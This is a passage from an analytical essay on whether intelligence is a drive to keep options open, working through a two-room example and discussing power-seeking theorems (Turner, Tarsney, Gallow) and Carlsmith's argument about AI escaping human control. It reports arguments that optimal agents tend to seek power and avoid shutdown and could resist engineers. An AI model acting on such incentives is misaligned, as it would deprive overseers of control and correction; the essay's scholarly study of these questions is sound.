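The rooms rank in the same order by path entropy and by empowerment, the quantities on which two of the drives are based. The path entropy in the table is in natural units and assumes that an agent in B chooses at random.

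| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the best outcome | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Share of goals the room serves best | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Path entropy | 0 | ln 3, about 1.10 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | about 1.58 bits |

The match is perfect if the agent has to pick a room before it learns its goal. It can then judge the rooms only by their averages, so it should always enter B, as an agent with either drive would. This case most strongly supports Wissner-Gross and Freer's argument that keeping many futures within reach helps an agent cope with unforeseen changes.

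### Where the match ends

Now suppose the agent knows its goal and values A's outcome at 0.9 and the outcomes in B at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The competent choice is A, because it gets the agent what it most wants. A definition of intelligence as keeping options open would count that choice as a mistake. The same is true for a quarter of all goals.

An agent that uses a goal to choose among outcomes loses little by always entering B. It gets 3/4 on average if it picks the best outcome in B, compared with 4/5 if it picks the best of all four. An agent with only the drive has no reason to prefer any of the three outcomes in B. If it picks at random, it gets 1/2 on average, which is no better than entering A, so the extra options help only an agent that can use them for a goal.

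Competence and drive also lead to different choices when entering B carries a penalty. If entering B subtracts 0.25 from the value the agent gets, whatever its goal, only about half of goals favour B. If it subtracts 0.5, only about 27 percent do. B's path entropy and empowerment don't change, so an agent that cares about nothing else would enter B however large the penalty. It would also keep accepting penalties for more options long after they had stopped being useful. Raising the number of outcomes in B from 3 to 300 multiplies the path entropy by about five, from 1.10 to 5.70, but raises the average value of the best outcome only from 0.75 to 0.997.

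The difference is clearest if the agent can wait in B indefinitely. While it waits, it can still reach any of the three outcomes or stay in B, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. Taking an outcome reduces this to 0. An agent driven by empowerment therefore waits forever, while an agent with a goal takes the outcome that best meets its goal. Even if waiting has its own random value, as each outcome does, waiting forever is the best choice for only one goal in five.

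The maximum occupancy principle produces a milder version of this behaviour. An agent that follows it values varied actions, and leaving is one of the actions available to it. If we count its actions and discount later steps as we did for the mouse in the cage, the agent has about a 77 percent chance of waiting at each step, so it lingers in B but eventually leaves.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

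The two-room example shows little about the world, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general version of the result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the agent's current state and action. They represent a highly intelligent agent by an optimal policy, one that gets as much discounted reward as possible.

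They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which is closer to 1 for more patient agents:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from s when R is the goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If the agent stays in whichever outcome it picks, room A's POWER is 1/2 and room B's is 3/4, the same averages as before.

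Their theorems don't rely on uniform random values. Any four different numbers, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The largest number is in B in 18 of these, so B is best for three quarters of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the arrangements of a reward function. They prove that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action gets at least as many votes as the second. One set of options includes a copy of another if relabelling the states turns the second set into part of the first. In this example, swapping A and its outcome with B and one of B's outcomes does this.

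This result holds for every discount factor, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no reason to favour B, because each room is equally likely to give the higher reward. Another of their theorems covers many more environments but applies only to agents that maximize their average reward in the very long run. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run possibilities.

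Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a final state that it never leaves. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states and remain in one of them. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score. They conclude that, for the same reason, agents of this kind tend to avoid being shut down.

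The same theorem that explains why agents seem to love options implies that most goals would lead an agent to stop waiting in room B, even though waiting keeps its options open. Turner and colleagues point out that an optimal robot tends not to idle forever in any particular spot, including the centre of a room, because most goals are better served somewhere else.

Optimal agents don't always seek POWER, even though POWER measures how well they can do. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of goals. This can happen when seeking POWER means taking a detour. Suppose a very patient agent can go straight to a room with two outcomes, or enter a lobby where it can stay for good or walk on to that room. The lobby keeps three possibilities open, but unless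 the agent would most like to stay there, going through it only wastes a step.

POWER can also differ between two situations that have the same empowerment. Suppose an agent passes through one of two early states and finishes in one of two late ones. In one layout, its first move determines both states, while in another it can choose them separately. The agent can reach the same number of states at each step in both layouts, so its empowerment is the same. But it has more POWER in the second layout for most distributions of goals, because it can get both the better early reward and the better late one.

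Turner and colleagues also consider agents that fall short of the optimum. Some policy would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER that counts only the policies an agent knows how to find. Under this definition, an agent that can only act at random has no more POWER in room B than in room A, and it gains POWER as it learns which actions lead where, so the value of having options depends on competence.

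The proofs assume a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, which most real tasks don't offer. They also count every arrangement of rewards equally, although designers try to specify good goals. Turner and colleagues say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) recounts that Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision rules that don't have to be optimal. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued, also on theoretical grounds, that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, assuming it has learned some goal compatible with its training.

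### How far power can predict choices

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much of this holds under even weaker assumptions about goals. It replaces rewards over time with finite decision trees and lets agents value the final outcomes in any way. Tarsney's "random agent" maximizes its expected utility, and its goal is drawn from a probability distribution that favours no outcome in advance, excludes no range of values and almost never makes every outcome equally good. The values of different outcomes need not be independent.

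In the two-room example, the best outcome is in B for three quarters of goals under any distribution where no outcome is favoured and ties never happen. This fraction is the most important number in the example, and unlike the averages of 1/2 and 3/4, it doesn't depend on uniform values.

Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. An agent clearly has more power if it can do everything it could do before and something else. If a builder adds a door from room B to room A's outcome, three quarters of goals now favour B and the rest favour neither room. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries in such cases.

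Survival fits this pattern if a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information fits it too, because an agent that learns something can still act as it would have otherwise. Tarsney acknowledges that both cases are somewhat idealized.

In some cases, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others makes the same choice. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can make any one of them 50 percent likely, with the others at 25 percent each. In another, it can make any one 90 percent likely, with the others at 5 percent each. The second position is better for the agent whichever outcome it prefers. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can improve an agent's position in this way, because they help with almost any goal. An agent would then accept at least a small risk to get them.

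Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, as the choice between the original two rooms does. Tarsney handles some of these choices by allowing outcomes to swap labels, much as Turner and colleagues do. A random agent is then at least as likely, but not necessarily more likely, to choose the position whose lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries.

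This method can't rank every pair of positions. For example, it can't rank these two rooms, which each give the agent partial control over the same four outcomes. In the veto room, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3. In the boost room, the agent picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets 1 in the veto room, where it can exclude the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the boost room. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, so it gets 1/3 in the veto room and 1/2 in the boost room. A random agent's likely choice of room depends on which type is more common, and Tarsney's assumptions don't specify that. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete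 ranking of positions can predict the choices of random agents.

A drive, by contrast, gives a complete ranking. The veto room has about 0.42 bits of empowerment and the boost room about 0.21, so an agent driven by empowerment always picks the veto room. Averaging over goals with uniform, independent values gives no preference, because both rooms are worth exactly the same on average, 0.6 each.

The gap narrows as an agent approaches what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Room B with its extra door gives this power over the four outcomes, so no other place serves any goal better. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney thinks the results may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do in a world where many agents limit each other and seeking power has significant downsides.

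Power in this sense also need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way, they couldn't all have that power.

### Gallow's doubts about random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that goals are random, and finds that much less follows than Bostrom and others suppose. If so, the three-quarters majority for room B is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligent agents will want options.

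Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose goal is unknown. Suppose we don't expect Sia to value any outcome more than another, our uncertainty about each value is symmetric, and learning one value tells us nothing about the rest. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever their consequences. For example, suppose a die rather than the agent selects one of room B's three outcomes. The average of their values is as likely to be below the value of A's outcome as above it, so only half of goals favour B. B's path entropy is still ln 3, but its empowerment falls to 0. Having more possible outcomes makes an agent with an unknown goal more likely to prefer a room only if the agent can choose among them.

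With more than two actions, an agent with random goals can be less likely to choose the option with more variety. Suppose Sia can choose between three rooms. Two each lead to one certain outcome, and in the third a die picks one of three outcomes. If the values of the outcomes follow a bell curve, Sia chooses each of the certain rooms about 35 percent of the time and the random one only about 29 percent. The random room's value is an average over three outcomes, so it tends to be closer to the middle and is less likely to be the highest. An agent driven by path entropy would always choose the random room.

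Gallow finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. If Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and can either take that day's prize or wait for the next, it will wait on the first day for nine tenths of goals. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. In a simple case, Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that determines the outcome. If Sia may also care about the change itself, there are three possible results, and two of them follow from keeping its desires. With random goals, Sia will therefore keep its desires two times out of three, for the same reason that it favours room B.

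But a bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Random goals make Sia more likely to play, because playing leads to further choices. In the two-room example, suppose the way into B kills the agent one time in six, and its death counts as a fifth outcome with its own random value. About 71 percent of goals still favour B. An agent driven by empowerment would also enter B, while one driven to maintain itself would enter A.

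This is compatible with the Pac-Man result because survival affects the available choices differently in the two cases. In Pac-Man, staying alive is the only way to keep many possibilities open, whereas staying safe in Gallow's game ends the choices. Random goals favour survival only where surviving leaves more options. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology, cognitive enhancement or resources.

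The more basic doubt is whether real goals resemble random ones. Gallow notes that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the many other things it could want. If engineers try to build an agent that wants A's outcome, succeed nine times out of ten, and get a random goal otherwise, then B suits only 7.5 percent of the agents they build. Gallow considers it an empirical question which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

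Whether B is better for most goals also depends on how we count outcomes. We counted three outcomes for B because we assumed that the differences between them matter to some goals. If they differ only in the colour of a wall, and no likely goal depends on that colour, then B in effect leads to one outcome and is better for half of goals. Anyone calculating path entropy or empowerment must also first decide which differences between outcomes matter.

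Clark replies to Gallow that if a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that people switch off too early will achieve less of it. This holds however common or rare the goal is, so the reply doesn't depend on a distribution over goals. Clark concedes that the argument establishes an incentive to stay switched on, but not how strong the incentive is or what the agent will do. The incentive is also narrower than a drive would be, because an agent that wants A's outcome has a reason to stay switched on until it gets there but no reason to enter B.

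### Does universal AI maximize empowerment?

In the arguments so far, keeping options open is an instrumental goal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues for a closer connection, claiming that an agent that learns to behave like AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, also comes to maximize a form of empowerment.

Hayashi and Takahashi's argument concerns Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Whereas AIXI searches through every possible plan, Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions and uses those predictions to estimate how good each action is. They add a penalty that depends on how far these self-predictions are from the optimal policy.

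Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment for cases where nobody can calculate it exactly. Imagine an observer who sees where the agent ended up and tries to guess which actions it took. The better the guesses, the more information the actions seem to carry. In simplified form:

Variational empowerment = empowerment − guessing error

The guessing error can't be negative, so the estimate never exceeds the true figure. Hayashi and Takahashi equate this error with the gap between Self-AIXI's predictions of its own actions and the optimal policy. They argue that as the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

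Catt and colleagues did prove part of this by showing that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches the best possible. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that its predictions must also approach the optimal policy, but equal rewards don't guarantee equal behaviour. If A's outcome and the best outcome in B are worth the same, one agent can always enter A and another always enter B with no difference in reward.

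Treating the policy gap as the guessing error is an interpretation. In the definition of variational empowerment, the observer sees a later state and guesses the probabilities of the actions that led to it. Hayashi and Takahashi replace these backward probabilities with the forward probabilities that a policy assigns to its next actions, but they don't derive the replacement from the definition.

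Even if we accept both steps, removing the error makes the estimate of empowerment accurate without increasing the empowerment itself. Suppose an agent's goal is the outcome in room A. It learns to enter A and to predict perfectly that it will. A has only one outcome, so the agent's empowerment there is 0 bits, and a perfect estimate is also 0. The gap is now zero, but the agent could have had 1.58 bits in room B.

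Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as "primarily conceptual". They are right that an agent might seek power because its designers gave it a drive for empowerment, or because power helps it get reward. But their argument doesn't show that AIXI has such a drive. The two-room example suggests that AIXI doesn't, because it would enter A whenever it knew A led to the greater reward.

### Land's claim that the means are the ends

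The philosopher Nick Land rejects the separation between intelligence and goals. In the essay *Against Orthogonality*, Land argues that the instrumental goals Omohundro describes, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land's main reason is that nature has only ever produced final goals by enlarging instrumental ones, and Land sees no scientific way to look for purposes outside nature. Pollack (2017) quotes the central passages in *Of Machines and Monkeys*.

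Pollack finds it plausible that love, loyalty and justice all began as means of spreading genes. But Pollack objects that Land can't know that a search for purposes beyond nature would fail. If no such purposes exist, Pollack adds, people are free to choose whatever goals they like, including the health and happiness of human societies.

In the two-room example, room B is worth 3/4 only because an agent can pick an outcome there that it values. If every outcome is worth the same, an agent with a goal has no reason to prefer B to A. Land's claim would instead make B the real end and treat the outcomes inside it as mere excuses for going there. Omohundro's argument likewise shows that the instrumental goals are useful for other things an agent wants. Land accepts the conclusion of that argument but dismisses the goals on which it depends.

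Land could reply that something first pursued as a means can become an end in itself. Animals may have begun to explore because exploring led to food, and some now seem to explore for its own sake. Similarly, an agent that had profited from B many times might come to want B for itself. This is possible, but the love of options would then be one final goal among others, which the orthogonality thesis allows. The evolutionary history also counts against Land's conclusion. If love and justice began as means to reproduction, then means have become many different final goals, which people pursue even when they do nothing for survival or resources.

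Land also expects intelligence that pursues its own improvement to outcompete intelligence that serves some other purpose. That depends on what the competition rewards. If agents succeed by reaching valuable outcomes, the one that knows its goal and chooses freely between the rooms averages 4/5, while one that enters B and picks at random averages 1/2. If success means only remaining active with options left, the agent that waits in B forever wins. Competition could therefore produce a drive like the one Land describes, but only in some environments.

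The usual reply to Land is Omohundro's point that an intelligent agent would protect its final goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) weakens this reply by arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, rationality alone would not stop an agent that wants A's outcome from coming to want something else, but it would not push the agent towards wanting B either.

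## Whether the disagreement is only about words

Bostrom holds that a highly intelligent machine could want nothing except to count grains of sand. Under a drive-based definition, a machine that wanted only this could not be highly intelligent. The two sides use "intelligent" differently, so they might agree about what every possible machine would do and disagree only about which ones to call intelligent.

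### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell whether a disagreement is only about words. He begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west in turn, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and then behind it, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him throughout. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so the disagreement ends once someone separates the two meanings.

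Roughly, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others.

Asking people to define their terms often doesn't help, because few words have clean definitions. Chalmers suggests banning the contested word and its synonyms, then checking whether the parties can still state part of their original disagreement. People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer will probably still disagree about who held the knife. Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else they can describe without the word "planet".

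The test may not work for words so basic that people can't state a real disagreement without them. Chalmers's candidates include "conscious" and the moral "ought". People could agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. "Intelligent" doesn't seem this basic in this dispute, because both sides can describe what a machine can do and what it pursues without the word.

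Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. But Chalmers points out that words can still matter in practice. For example, whether an act counts as "torture" affects how people respond to it.

### Replacing "intelligence"

If we ban "intelligence" from the orthogonality thesis and let D stand for whichever drive a definition favours, we get two different sentences:

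- More or less any level of competence can go with more or less any final goal.
- More or less any strength of drive D can go with more or less any final goal.

Defenders of the thesis mean the sentence about competence. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, Armstrong complains that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term. Armstrong still writes "intelligent agent", but as a synonym for "efficient agent". The question is whether the agent can achieve its goals in general situations, not whether its inner workings fit somebody's definition of intelligence. Armstrong's informal test for a goal is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream wherever it starts, making ice cream is one of its goals.

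The sentence about drive D is false by stipulation. Having D, in the sense these definitions require, means pursuing a certain quantity for its own sake, so a machine with a strong drive of this kind can't have counting sand as its only final goal. Bostrom could accept this without changing his position, because it leaves open whether a highly competent machine must have D.

Confusion arises when someone reads a claim about the drive as a claim about competence. Wissner-Gross writes in Edge's *Engines Of Freedom* that destructive behaviour by machines would be "highly unintelligent", because it is hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom of action. This is plausible but debatable if it describes machines that seek freedom of action, since a machine might gain freedom by destroying whatever restrains it. The essay itself suggests that, for safety, designers should consider having machines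 maximize humanity's freedom of action rather than their own. The claim doesn't follow if it describes competent machines, because an irreversible act may be the best way to reach a machine's goal, and a more competent machine is more likely to find it. Ambiguity can also affect arguments on the other side. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book.

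Armstrong tried a substitution too, in an earlier online draft of *General purpose intelligence*. "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, but "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. The draft quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The comparison shows how much the word "rational" adds to the claim's plausibility, but it isn't a clean test, because Armstrong also replaced "follow the same morality" with "accomplish the same task", and people who share a morality do many different jobs. Without that second change, the claim would be that all superefficient algorithms would follow the same morality, which sounds doubtful but not ridiculous.

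### The claim that survives

One disagreement remains after the ban: whether highly competent systems will in fact have drive D.

"Have" must mean that they pursue D's quantity as a final goal. If pursuing it as a means were enough, the claim would be a form of instrumental convergence, which Bostrom accepts. The useful evidence therefore comes from situations where the drive and the goal would lead to different actions, such as when an agent that wants the outcome in room A must choose between the two rooms.

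The claim also comes in several strengths, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim about highly competent systems without D | A comparable claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can coherently conceive of one | No triangle has four sides | A coherent description of one |
| None is possible | No water lacks hydrogen | A case that is really possible, not just imaginable |
| Physical law rules them out | No machine runs forever without energy | A working example, or a design that physics allows |
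| They are rare among the systems people build | Few cars have three wheels | A fair survey that finds many |

A single working example would refute every claim in the table except the one about rarity.

Bostrom says that one can easily conceive of an AI whose only final goal is to count grains of sand. This is some evidence, but people can seem to conceive of impossible things, such as a mathematician discovering the largest prime number, which doesn't exist. A description that others can check is better evidence, and Wyeth and Hutter's generalization of AIXI provides one. Its utility function can rank histories by the number of grains counted, giving later grains less weight. The mathematics specifies how this agent chooses its actions, and D is not among its final goals. This refutes the claim that nobody can conceive of such a system.

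It also counts heavily against the claim that none is possible. Before chemists analysed water, people could imagine it without hydrogen, yet if water is H₂O, such water could never have existed. Their imagination misled them because water has a hidden composition. Competence has no hidden composition in this sense, since it consists in how well a system achieves goals. If we can describe, without contradiction, a system that achieves its goals extremely well, no later discovery about its insides could show that it was incompetent.

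Whether physical law allows such an agent is a separate question, because nobody can build AIXI. An ordinary chess program that gives up options in order to win is a working exception, but a narrow one. To address general competence, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like designer a goal and asking it to design an agent that could exist in our world and would serve that goal. If no such agent can exist, even this designer must fail, and so must a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and they do put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks physics forbids the agent.

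One part of the argument works less well against drives towards survival. Armstrong suggests that the threat of death could motivate the society to design the agent, but people who work on a strange project under that threat are still trying to survive. The example shows that a survival drive can motivate people to pursue almost any instrumental goal, but it doesn't show that a competent system can lack the drive.

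To support the physical claim, a drive theorist would need to derive it from established physics. The causal entropic force does not help, because real particles do not obey it. Kappen also argues that the published equation gives no force in the simulated systems. Fagan offers a physical account of intelligence that contains no such drive.

The claim that exceptions are rare is the hardest to dismiss. It is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which agents are possible. Armstrong distinguishes between agents with a given goal that could exist in theory and those that people could build, and says the paper's results do not prove the thesis for the latter. A survey to test the rarity claim would need rules for which systems to include, how competent they must be and how to tell whether D is a final goal.

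Armstrong's draft raises a difficulty for anyone who expects convergence on a few goals. Designers who want something else will try to prevent it, and if they fail, it is unclear why their mistakes should all lead to the same goal. A drive theorist can partly answer that options and survival help with many goals, so training might repeatedly reward an agent for pursuing them until it values them for their own sake. That is a hypothesis about how agents learn, and no definition of "intelligence" can establish it.

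### Could science discover that intelligence is a drive?

A drive theorist's best reply is that a scientific definition can be a discovery, not a choice of words. Wissner-Gross opens the 2013 talk with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a machine can think is about as interesting as asking whether a submarine can swim. Wissner-Gross answers that engineers could build machines that swim and fly only by understanding the physical mechanisms of swimming and flight. Intelligence might also have an underlying mechanism to discover.

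The strongest support for the reply is an analogy with chemistry. People used the word "water" for thousands of years without knowing that water is H₂O, and the fact that they didn't mean "H₂O" by the word doesn't show that the chemists were wrong. Similarly, the fact that most people don't mean "a drive to keep options open" by "intelligence" doesn't show that intelligence is something else.

But the chemists had several kinds of evidence. People already agreed that rain, rivers and wells contained water, so chemists could choose samples without knowing its composition. They could split water into hydrogen and oxygen and make it again from them. They found the same composition in sample after sample, and this composition helped explain how water behaves, such as why it boils at a much higher temperature than similar small molecules.

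The claim that intelligence is a drive needs comparable support. Researchers would have to choose clear cases of intelligence without checking for the drive, find the drive in all of them, and show that it explains their abilities. The evidence so far falls well short of this. Wissner-Gross cites game-playing programs in support of the drive, so it would be awkward to exclude a program that gives up its options to win. The drive also explains only part of what a system can do, since success depends on how well the system predicts the results of its actions.

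A drive theorist could deny that a highly competent system without the drive is a counterexample by comparing it to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. But chemists had good reasons to exclude fool's gold, which is less dense than gold, shatters under a hammer and contains iron and sulphur. To exclude a competent machine on similar grounds, a drive theorist would have to find some important difference in how it learns, plans or copes with new problems. If the only difference is that it lacks the drive, excluding it just assumes that intelligence requires the drive.

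The word "intelligence" might instead turn out to be like "jade", which people used for what mineralogists later found to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Several mechanisms might produce competence, just as aeroplanes fly by getting lift from their wings while balloons float. A drive to keep options open might be one of those mechanisms.

Even if science showed that intelligence is drive D, that would not affect the competence version of orthogonality. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition. If water is H₂O, that liquid isn't water, but people could still drown in it. Likewise, a machine without D would not in that case be intelligent, but it could still be very good at achieving its goals.

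Chalmers similarly argues that philosophers who say they care what knowledge or meaning "really is" would do better to name the explanatory role that interests them and show what can fill it.

### A measure of capacity with no goal

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that mentions neither a goal nor a drive:

Intelligence density = log N / C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs. Outputs are independent if knowing one hardly helps to predict another. C is the length of the system's full description, including its program and data. It is measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2.

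A table of all the products of single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is about 700 bits and the density is about 0.01. Long multiplication needs this table plus about 100 bits of rules, and those 800 bits are enough to multiply numbers of any length. Choi counts 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so the density is about 6.6n/800, or about 0.83 for 100-digit numbers and 8.3 for 1,000-digit ones. A table can cover longer numbers only by storing more answers, so its density falls. Choi says a system "knows" a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain grows while its description stays the same length.

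Long multiplication meets this standard without pursuing any goal, even a general one like that built into Wissner-Gross's Entropica software. Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the formula measures the computational capacity that makes achieving them possible.

This capacity is not quite the same as competence, because the formula ignores whether answers are correct. Choi would call a system with a high score and wrong answers "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer" rather than unintelligent. A truly random source also technically meets the criterion, so Choi relies on correctness as a separate test. The measure therefore can't show that highly competent agents without drives exist, but it does show that a precise definition of intelligence need not include a drive.

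Choi also considers the objection that the formula merely redefines intelligence, and replies that researchers have no agreed definition for it to depart from. Choi says the formula measures intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in nature regardless of how people classify things. If it isn't, Choi says, the formula still measures a real quantity that helps to explain things.

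The claim about natural kinds needs more argument. Fagan's ratio of work to information processed is also a physical quantity, and even if there were a natural kind, we still wouldn't know which formula measures it. The fallback is more convincing, but a drive theorist can use it too. Empowerment, for example, is a well-defined quantity whether or not anyone calls it intelligence.

Chalmers expects most contested philosophical terms to have several useful concepts near them, each suited to a different role. Choi treats Legg and Hutter's measure in much this way, as a complement rather than a competitor. Theirs measures how well an agent can adapt to different environments, while Choi's measures how much a fixed mechanism can do within one domain.

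## Which sense of intelligence the risk argument needs

The argument for catastrophic risk from AI does not need an agreed meaning of "intelligence", provided that each step names the property it relies on. Written out, it has four premises:

1. An AI system may become able to escape human control.
2. A system with that ability could have almost any final goal.
3. Most such goals would give the system a reason to gain power.
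4. People may build systems of this kind that have harmful goals and act on them.

If all four premises are true, people could lose control of their future. The argument depends most on the premise about building harmful systems. The premises about goals and power are versions of Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses.

| Premise | Competence | A built-in drive | Goal-directedness |
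|---|---|---|---|
| Able to escape control | Needed, at tasks that bring power | Not needed | Not needed |
| Almost any final goal | Needed, in a sense that leaves the goal open | Would make the premise false | Not needed |
| A reason to gain power | Needed to notice the reason | Not needed | Needed only if the system is to act on the reason |
| Built with harmful goals and acts on them | Needed, enough to do serious harm | Not needed | Needed |

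### Escaping human control

Whether a system can escape depends on what it can do, so this premise concerns its competence, not its motives. The competence need not be general. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires only "advanced capability". A system has this if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Such a system need not be superintelligent or count as AGI, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together.

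Universal intelligence covers far more than this. Suppose the shortest program that describes our world, with its people and computer networks, is 1,000 bits long. All the environments built on that description would together have a weight of at most about 2^(−1,000). Two systems could then have almost exactly the same universal intelligence even though only one could persuade people to let it out of a laboratory. A system that was useless in most computable environments could still be dangerous in ours.

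A system needs some breadth of ability to escape human control, because it has to cope with whatever people try in order to contain it. Deep Blue could do nothing about a person who unplugged it. A system also needs an opportunity, so an AI that is mediocre at hacking but already runs a bank's computers may be closer to escaping than a brilliant one on an isolated machine.

### Almost any final goal

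This premise needs a goal-relative sense of intelligence, but not Bostrom's full thesis. Researchers could cast doubt on the orthogonality thesis by proving that a highly competent machine can't have counting sand as its sole goal. But people would be hardly any safer if the machine could still have its owner's profits or winning a war as its sole goal. To defeat the risk argument, a critic has to show that competence rules out harmful goals, not just odd ones.

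### A reason to gain power

The power-seeking theorems support this premise under idealized assumptions. They describe which actions serve most goals, so they don't require a drive. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false of real systems.

One of Carlsmith's examples is an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns. During certain storms, a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A. That may do great harm to town B, but the system isn't trying to gain power. It would be trying to gain power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries to town A, or resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid. A system could have a reason to do these things and still never consider them, perhaps because training had steered it away from such plans.

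Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how much effort it takes. Critics point out that most people don't devote their lives to seeking power. Carlsmith replies that founding a billion-dollar company is rarely worth the effort, but that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In an experiment by OpenAI, two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. This shows that training can teach an agent to acquire resources as a means to another goal. The experiment is weaker evidence about systems whose designers try to prevent this behaviour, because nobody was trying to prevent it in the game.

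### Acting on harmful goals

The last premise also assumes that the system is goal-directed, which no test score can establish. Suppose two equally competent systems get the same score on an exam about running a company. One answers the questions and stops, while the other would use the same knowledge to take over the company if it got the chance.

Even a test that requires planning doesn't show what a system will do afterwards. Carlsmith notes that a system may plan in pursuit of an objective when given a task but have no continuing objective otherwise. As with universal intelligence, a high score on such a test doesn't show what a system's motives are.

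The case for this premise therefore has to rest on how people build AI. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems that plan and understand their situation: they would be useful, they might be the cheapest to build with the available techniques, and planning might appear as a by-product of training for something else. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, since tasks such as running a business seem to call for choosing actions by their likely results.

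Breaking the work into parts may not avoid this. One system could propose business plans, another could estimate their earnings, another could check whether a panel of judges would find them ethical, and another could assign the tasks. Together they would run the company, though none of them would be trying to. On the other hand, Carlsmith thinks people have often been wrong to infer that a machine must do a task the way humans do.

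### Müller and Cannon's objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) think the risk argument uses "intelligence" in different senses in its premises. The same mistake occurs in the argument that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and therefore no feathers are dark. Both premises are true only if "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

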